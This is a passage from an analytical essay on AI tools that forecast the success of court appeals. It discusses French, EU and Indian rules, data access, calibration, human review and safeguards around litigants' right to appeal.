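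The case was mainly about drafting documents, but a vendor who advertises "90% accurate" forecasts would also need evidence for that figure. The approach works less well against a general chatbot whose maker promises nothing about appeals, because if the chatbot estimates someone's chance of winning at 60%, there may be no advertising claim to challenge.

Regulators could also check a tool before people rely on it. In a January 2018 report on open court data, commissioned by the French government, the law professor Loïc Cadiet recommended transparency, light public oversight and certification for predictive tools, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. France adopted an optional certification for online platforms that settle disputes, according to another answer from the Assemblée nationale, but it would be of little help to a person choosing between two forecasts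 of an appeal.

### May judges be profiled?

France has the strictest limits on forecasts about individual judges. Article 33 of Law 2019-222 makes it a crime to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of "evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices". The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Someone could commit the offence without meaning to rank judges, because the effect is enough.

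Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) proposed the ban in *Amendement n° 1425* to prevent rankings of judges by how harsh they are or how likely they are to side with women over men.

Most outcome prediction remains legal in France. A tool may forecast an appeal from the area of law or from the wording of the first ruling, as the Brazilian models do. The legality is less clear when a small court has only one judge for a type of case, since statistics about the court then describe that judge. Zambrano's study of French custody appeals, described earlier, compared individual judges under pseudonyms, but a researcher has to use the judges' identities at some point to group their rulings.

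The main argument for the ban is that profiles would let parties shop for judges and pressure them. France's Constitutional Council accepted this reasoning when it upheld the ban in March 2019. The ban also had support from pommedeterresautee, who had built SupraLegem, a website that analysed French rulings. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, pommedeterresautee argues that judges' names added nothing to that kind of analysis but made misuse easier. Lera and colleagues likewise found that information about the judge added little to their forecasts, though Zambrano's models did better when trained on a single judge.

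The main argument against the ban is that courts act in public and should be open to scrutiny. In *Amendement n° CL725*, which they later withdrew, Forteza and Belhamiti (2018) pointed out that no European country hid judges' names and that public hearings were a constitutional principle. A litigant complaining of bias would also need to reveal patterns such as a judge regularly favouring one sex. In the United States, Sen's test of whether appeal courts treated Black judges differently was possible only because the judges' identities were available. The ban also does not affect what experienced lawyers know about judges from appearing before them, so it may most disadvantage newcomers and people without lawyers.

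A crude ranking of judges can be worse than none, because a judge's recorded rate is unreliable when based on only a few dozen decisions. Approved researchers could study pseudonymised records and publish their methods and margins of error, which would expose patterns of bias without ranking judges. French law would need an explicit exception to protect these researchers legally.

No prosecution under Article 33 is widely known, so its effect is hard to measure. It may have kept rankings off the market without any trials, but many people in the justice system do not think it has solved the problem. UNSA Services judiciaires and Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), which represent court staff and judges, warned the government that generative AI was making the publication of names a greater threat to their members' safety and independence. Ecologist deputies at the Assemblée nationale proposed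 an amendment requesting a report on the risks of companies processing court data, including the rating of judges.

Anyone can now paste a judge's published rulings into a chatbot and ask how that judge tends to decide. A criminal ban in France covers this in principle, but the police would rarely find out. In the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025), a working group therefore agreed almost unanimously that courts should remove the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from every ruling before publication. Courts currently leave a judge's name in the ruling unless disclosing it would threaten someone's safety or privacy. The group would also keep the criminal ban.

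### What courts may use

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if judicial authorities, or others on their behalf, use them to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a particular case. Systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution are also high-risk. A program that proposes how an appeal should end therefore falls into this category. Its provider must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep records, test accuracy and make human oversight possible.

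A tool sold to litigants, lawyers or insurers falls outside this category, even if it uses the same model as a court's tool, because the classification depends on intended use and a party is not a judicial authority. The Act therefore does not require the accuracy testing it requires for a court's tool when the user is a person deciding whether to appeal, although that person is less able than a judge to spot a bad forecast. A tool used by a state legal aid body might fall under a separate high-risk category for deciding who receives essential public services, but it is unclear whether legal aid counts as one.

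According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as these. European courts that adopt prediction software before then will do so without these protections, although data protection law and their own procedural rules still apply.

India's Supreme Court has proposed stricter rules. Its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published in June, would encourage courts to adopt AI but forbid them to use it for "dispute-outcome prediction". Courts could offer chatbots that explain their procedures, so a losing party could learn from one the deadline for an appeal but not the chance of winning. The table compares the draft with the EU rules, based on a reading of both texts.

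| Use of the software | EU AI Act | India's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes the result of an appeal to a judge | High-risk | Forbidden |
| Puts appeals in order by their chance of success | Probably high-risk | Probably forbidden, although courts may use AI for "docket prioritisation" |
| Flags finished rulings that depart from the norm | Possibly exempt from the high-risk duties | Unclear: courts may analyse performance but not monitor judges |
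| Gives a litigant, lawyer or insurer a forecast | Outside the category for courts | Outside the ban |

India's draft ban on outcome prediction is weaker than it looks because it is not on the draft's list of absolute prohibitions, which includes risk scores for defendants and predictions of how a party will behave. The ban appears instead in a proviso to the principle that courts should favour responsible AI. A chief justice may relax most of the rules but may not violate the general principles, so the ban's strength depends on whether the proviso counts as one of them. The draft's special complaints procedure also covers only the listed prohibitions, so a party who discovered that a judge had used a forecast would have to look for another remedy.

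Legal research tools create another gap, because their answers can also be forecasts. A government minister told parliament in July that an AI research assistant for Indian judges was being piloted, according to *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026). A judge might use such a tool for legal research, such as asking how appeal courts usually treat a certain clause. If the tool summarised 50 similar appeals and reported that 45 had failed, its answer would also be a forecast.

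The rules could still change. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that an association of Supreme Court lawyers urged caution about using AI in the judicial system. A later Hindi news article from Jagran still describes the regulations as a draft. Each High Court's chief justice would decide when the regulations take effect in that court and the courts below it, so protection could vary from state to state.

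### Who gets the data

A forecast for the public needs public records, and the gaps in American court data described earlier affect even paying customers. When researchers looked up how many summary judgment opinions one Texas federal judge had issued in patent cases, commercial products returned counts from 9 to 32. Foundations already support some legal technology for people on low incomes, and large law firms could contribute part of their budgets for free legal work.

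France publishes court rulings free of charge, in stages. *Les institutions judiciaires* gives a timetable under which criminal rulings from the lower courts would be published by the end of 2024 and those from the appeal courts a year later. A tool trained on first rulings and their outcomes on appeal needs both sets, and a reliable way to match each first ruling to its appeal.

The French working group's proposals would make it harder to build prediction tools from open data. The group wants to remove company names and places as well as personal names, and to license fuller versions to professional users and researchers, who would pay for the service. Removing these details would protect people and businesses, but it could also hide whether the same insurer keeps winning. A small charity might not be able to afford the fuller version it needs to check a tool for bias towards repeat players.

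The draft would give Indian courts tighter control over their data. A supplier could not use the data beyond the agreed project or retrain a model on it without written approval, and the court would own any tool built mainly from the data or hold a permanent free licence to it. This could stop a company from turning public records into a private advantage. But if outsiders find it harder to obtain the data, they must rely more on the court's own account of how well its software works.

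Courts could help outsiders test forecasts without publishing names. For each appealable ruling, they could release the type of case, whether each side had a lawyer, whether anyone appealed, and how the appeal ended. A shared code would link the original ruling to the ruling on appeal. Partial wins, settlements and withdrawals would need separate labels so that developers did not count them all as defeats. Clerks would have to record these details consistently, and courts would have to check that rare combinations of details did not identify anyone.

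### Publishing calibration

A vendor could publish how closely its predicted chances of success match actual results for each type of case and party. This would show whether a tool is accurate for insurers but too pessimistic for people without lawyers.

Checking forecasts separately for each group of appeals requires many results. A vendor needs about 250 results to measure a success rate of 20% to within five percentage points either way. Ten types of case, two types of party and five bands of probability make 100 combinations, so the vendor would need about 25,000 appeals. That is more than a year's total for the six groups of American federal appeals in the first section's table. If the vendor compared only the average forecast with the actual success rate for each type of case and party, 5,000 appeals would be enough.

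Vendors have little reason to publish unflattering figures, so regulators or large customers would have to demand them. It also matters who checks the tools. CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, calls in its ethical charter for independent outside experts to certify that such systems are transparent, neutral and fair. India's draft requires yearly in-house audits of court software and forbids sharing code or datasets with outsiders for an audit elsewhere. A court could keep its code secret and still let outsiders compare forecasts, sealed in advance, with the later rulings.

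Even perfect calibration figures cannot reveal the mistaken 10% forecast that nobody tests, so this safeguard depends on others that produce the missing results.

### Showing uncertainty and reasons

The tool could have shown the range that fitted its data, about 1% to 32%, instead of the mistaken 10%. A person who needs a 13.6% chance would then see that past results are not enough to decide whether to appeal, and that it may be worth asking a lawyer.

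The developer could add a range at almost no cost, but some people with hopeless appeals will focus on the upper end and go ahead with them. Others may find the range confusing. Testing the display on users before release would show whether they understand it, and regulators could require such tests for tools sold to the public.

Reasons are harder to provide. A statistical model may give a low score because of who the lawyer is, which explains the score but gives no information about the ruling. The British experiment also suggests that an explanation can make people less willing to appeal without helping them understand any errors in their case.

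A useful display would separate the legal reasons for a prediction from the statistical ones and list the material the tool did not analyse. If a judge overlooked a medical report, for example, telling the claimant that the tool analysed only the ruling could be more useful than a long explanation. American states could help by making clear that providing these legal and statistical reasons is not practising law without a licence.

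### No refusal of help on a score alone

A law firm or legal aid body could require a person to review every case before refusing it. This would protect people whose score reflects something other than their argument, such as a tenant who scores badly in an eviction case because of an old conviction.

EU data protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a company that sells viability scores to law firms, although it is uncertain whether being turned down by one law firm is a serious enough effect.

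In the Brazilian example, reviewing the cases of the 785 people with unfavourable forecasts would cost 39,250 at 50 each. That is about 380 for each of the 103 who would go on to win, assuming the reviewer finds them all. The Brazilian judges and clerks did only slightly better than chance, so a quick second look at the same ruling would miss many. Reviewers would need the person's own account and the important documents, which would make the review slower and more expensive.

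The review could also become a formality. A legal aid body could check this by publishing how often its reviewers depart from the score and how those cases end. The rule would do less at private firms, since a lawyer may still turn down a case for being unprofitable. Government agencies could fill some of those gaps by watching which claims private lawyers avoid and bringing a few themselves, as El Dorado County did in *Elisa B.*

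Developers could also give unusual claims a better chance by training a tool repeatedly on the few that succeeded, but the tool would then overstate how often such claims succeed. If five of 100 novel claims succeed and the training data contains ten copies of each winner, the apparent success rate rises from 5% to 34%. It would be safer to leave the forecast unchanged and add a separate alert that courts have sometimes accepted a similar analogy.

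### Keeping forecasts from judges

If a court withholds forecasts from its judges until they have decided, the forecasts cannot anchor the judges' decisions or influence the rulings that later appear to confirm them. However, the judges also lose any help the software could have given them. That help could be substantial if models average out the effects of fatigue and mood, as the bail research suggests.

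A compromise is to show the forecast only after a judge has recorded a provisional decision. The judge could then look again at a surprising result, and the court could measure how often forecasts change decisions. The forecast could still anchor the judge at this second stage, so the judge should have to give a reason from the case for any change. Court leaders would have to adopt the procedure, and the software would have to enforce the order.

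Such a rule also has to cover what the parties file. An insurer could attach a forecast to its request that an appellant provide security for costs. India's draft forbids parties to submit AI output as independent evidence without disclosing its origin, which seems to allow a forecast that a party labels as AI output. Courts could prevent this by refusing to consider forecasts of their own decisions.

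None of this would stop a judge from consulting a chatbot in private. Training and professional discipline may discourage it, but a court cannot easily detect it.

### Funding appeals that the tool rates low

A funder could pay for some appeals with low forecasts to test the forecasts. Suppose the tool gives one type of appeal a 10% chance of success when the true chance is 30%, and a fund pays for 50 of these appeals. At the modest costs used earlier, the fund would spend about 60,000. If the results led the developer to correct the forecast, the 100 people a year who now give up would together gain about 180,000 a year.

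If the 10% forecast is right, the fund would spend about 70,000 and its clients would win about 50,000. Learning that the tool was accurate would cost a net 20,000, not counting the court's time and any legal costs the other side cannot recover. The fund should therefore concentrate on types of appeal that affect many people and for which the tool has few recent results.

The fund would have to choose at random among arguable appeals. If lawyers picked the most promising ones, a high success rate would reflect their selection rather than errors by the tool. The appellants would need to know that they might well lose, and the fund should cover anything they owed afterwards. Appeals against government agencies would be the fairest place to start, because a private respondent would have to defend a case brought partly for research.

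Charities, law firms and public bodies could pay for such a scheme. In England and Wales, ministers would first have to change the legal aid regulations, because the ordinary rules for full representation exclude cases with less than a 45% chance of success.

### Releasing a tool in stages

A court or legal aid body that offers forecasts could introduce them first in randomly chosen places. Comparing those places with the rest would show whether forecasts change who appeals, and whether poor or unrepresented people give up more often than others. This would delay access for some people if the tool is useful, but would limit how many people it affects if it is harmful.

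Releasing the tool court by court is easier than choosing individuals to receive it, but it requires more cases. Suppose an experiment that chose individuals would need 1,100 losing parties in each group. If each court supplied 200, and people within a court were slightly more alike than people in different courts (a correlation of 0.01), a court-by-court release would need about 3,300 in each group, from about 17 courts. The organisers would also have to publish their measures in advance and agree on what result would make them withdraw the tool.

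India's draft provides for controlled tests of court software before its release and bars courts from using the output in real decisions. Such tests can measure accuracy without putting anyone at risk, but they can't show how people react to forecasts, and many of the harms arise from those reactions.

People can already get forecasts from general chatbots, so it is too late to release those forecasts gradually. A court could still test whether providing its own well-explained forecast leads to better decisions than the forecasts litigants find for themselves.

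### Where the right to appeal sets a limit

All these safeguards assume that a person with a low forecast may still appeal. A court that used the forecast to block a criminal appeal would face a different legal problem, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone convicted of a crime the right to have a higher court review the conviction and sentence. That right applies even if a well-calibrated tool puts the chance of success at 3%.

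Countries have more freedom in civil cases. The European Convention on Human Rights does not require them to offer civil appeals, but if they do, any limits on access must serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate. England can therefore require permission to appeal. The judge must still decide whether the appellant's argument has a real prospect of success, and a percentage drawn from other people's cases does not address the merits of that argument.

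The US Supreme Court held in *Coppedge v. United States* (1962) that a defendant who could not afford the fees had to show only that the appeal raised a non-frivolous issue. A court that required a minimum predicted chance of success from people with fee waivers would hold them to a stricter standard than people who pay.

Public bodies may consider an appeal's chance of success when deciding whether to fund it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), but found that refusing legal aid to two campaigners whom McDonald's had sued for libel had made their trial unfair. The court considered what was at stake for them, how complex the case was and whether they could represent themselves effectively. A legal aid body that looked only at a prediction tool's score would leave out these three factors.

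A court could use forecasts to decide which appeals to read first, if its rules allowed it. But if new appeals with higher scores kept arriving, appeals with low scores might never reach a judge. The court would need a maximum waiting time, after which a judge would read the appeal whatever its score.
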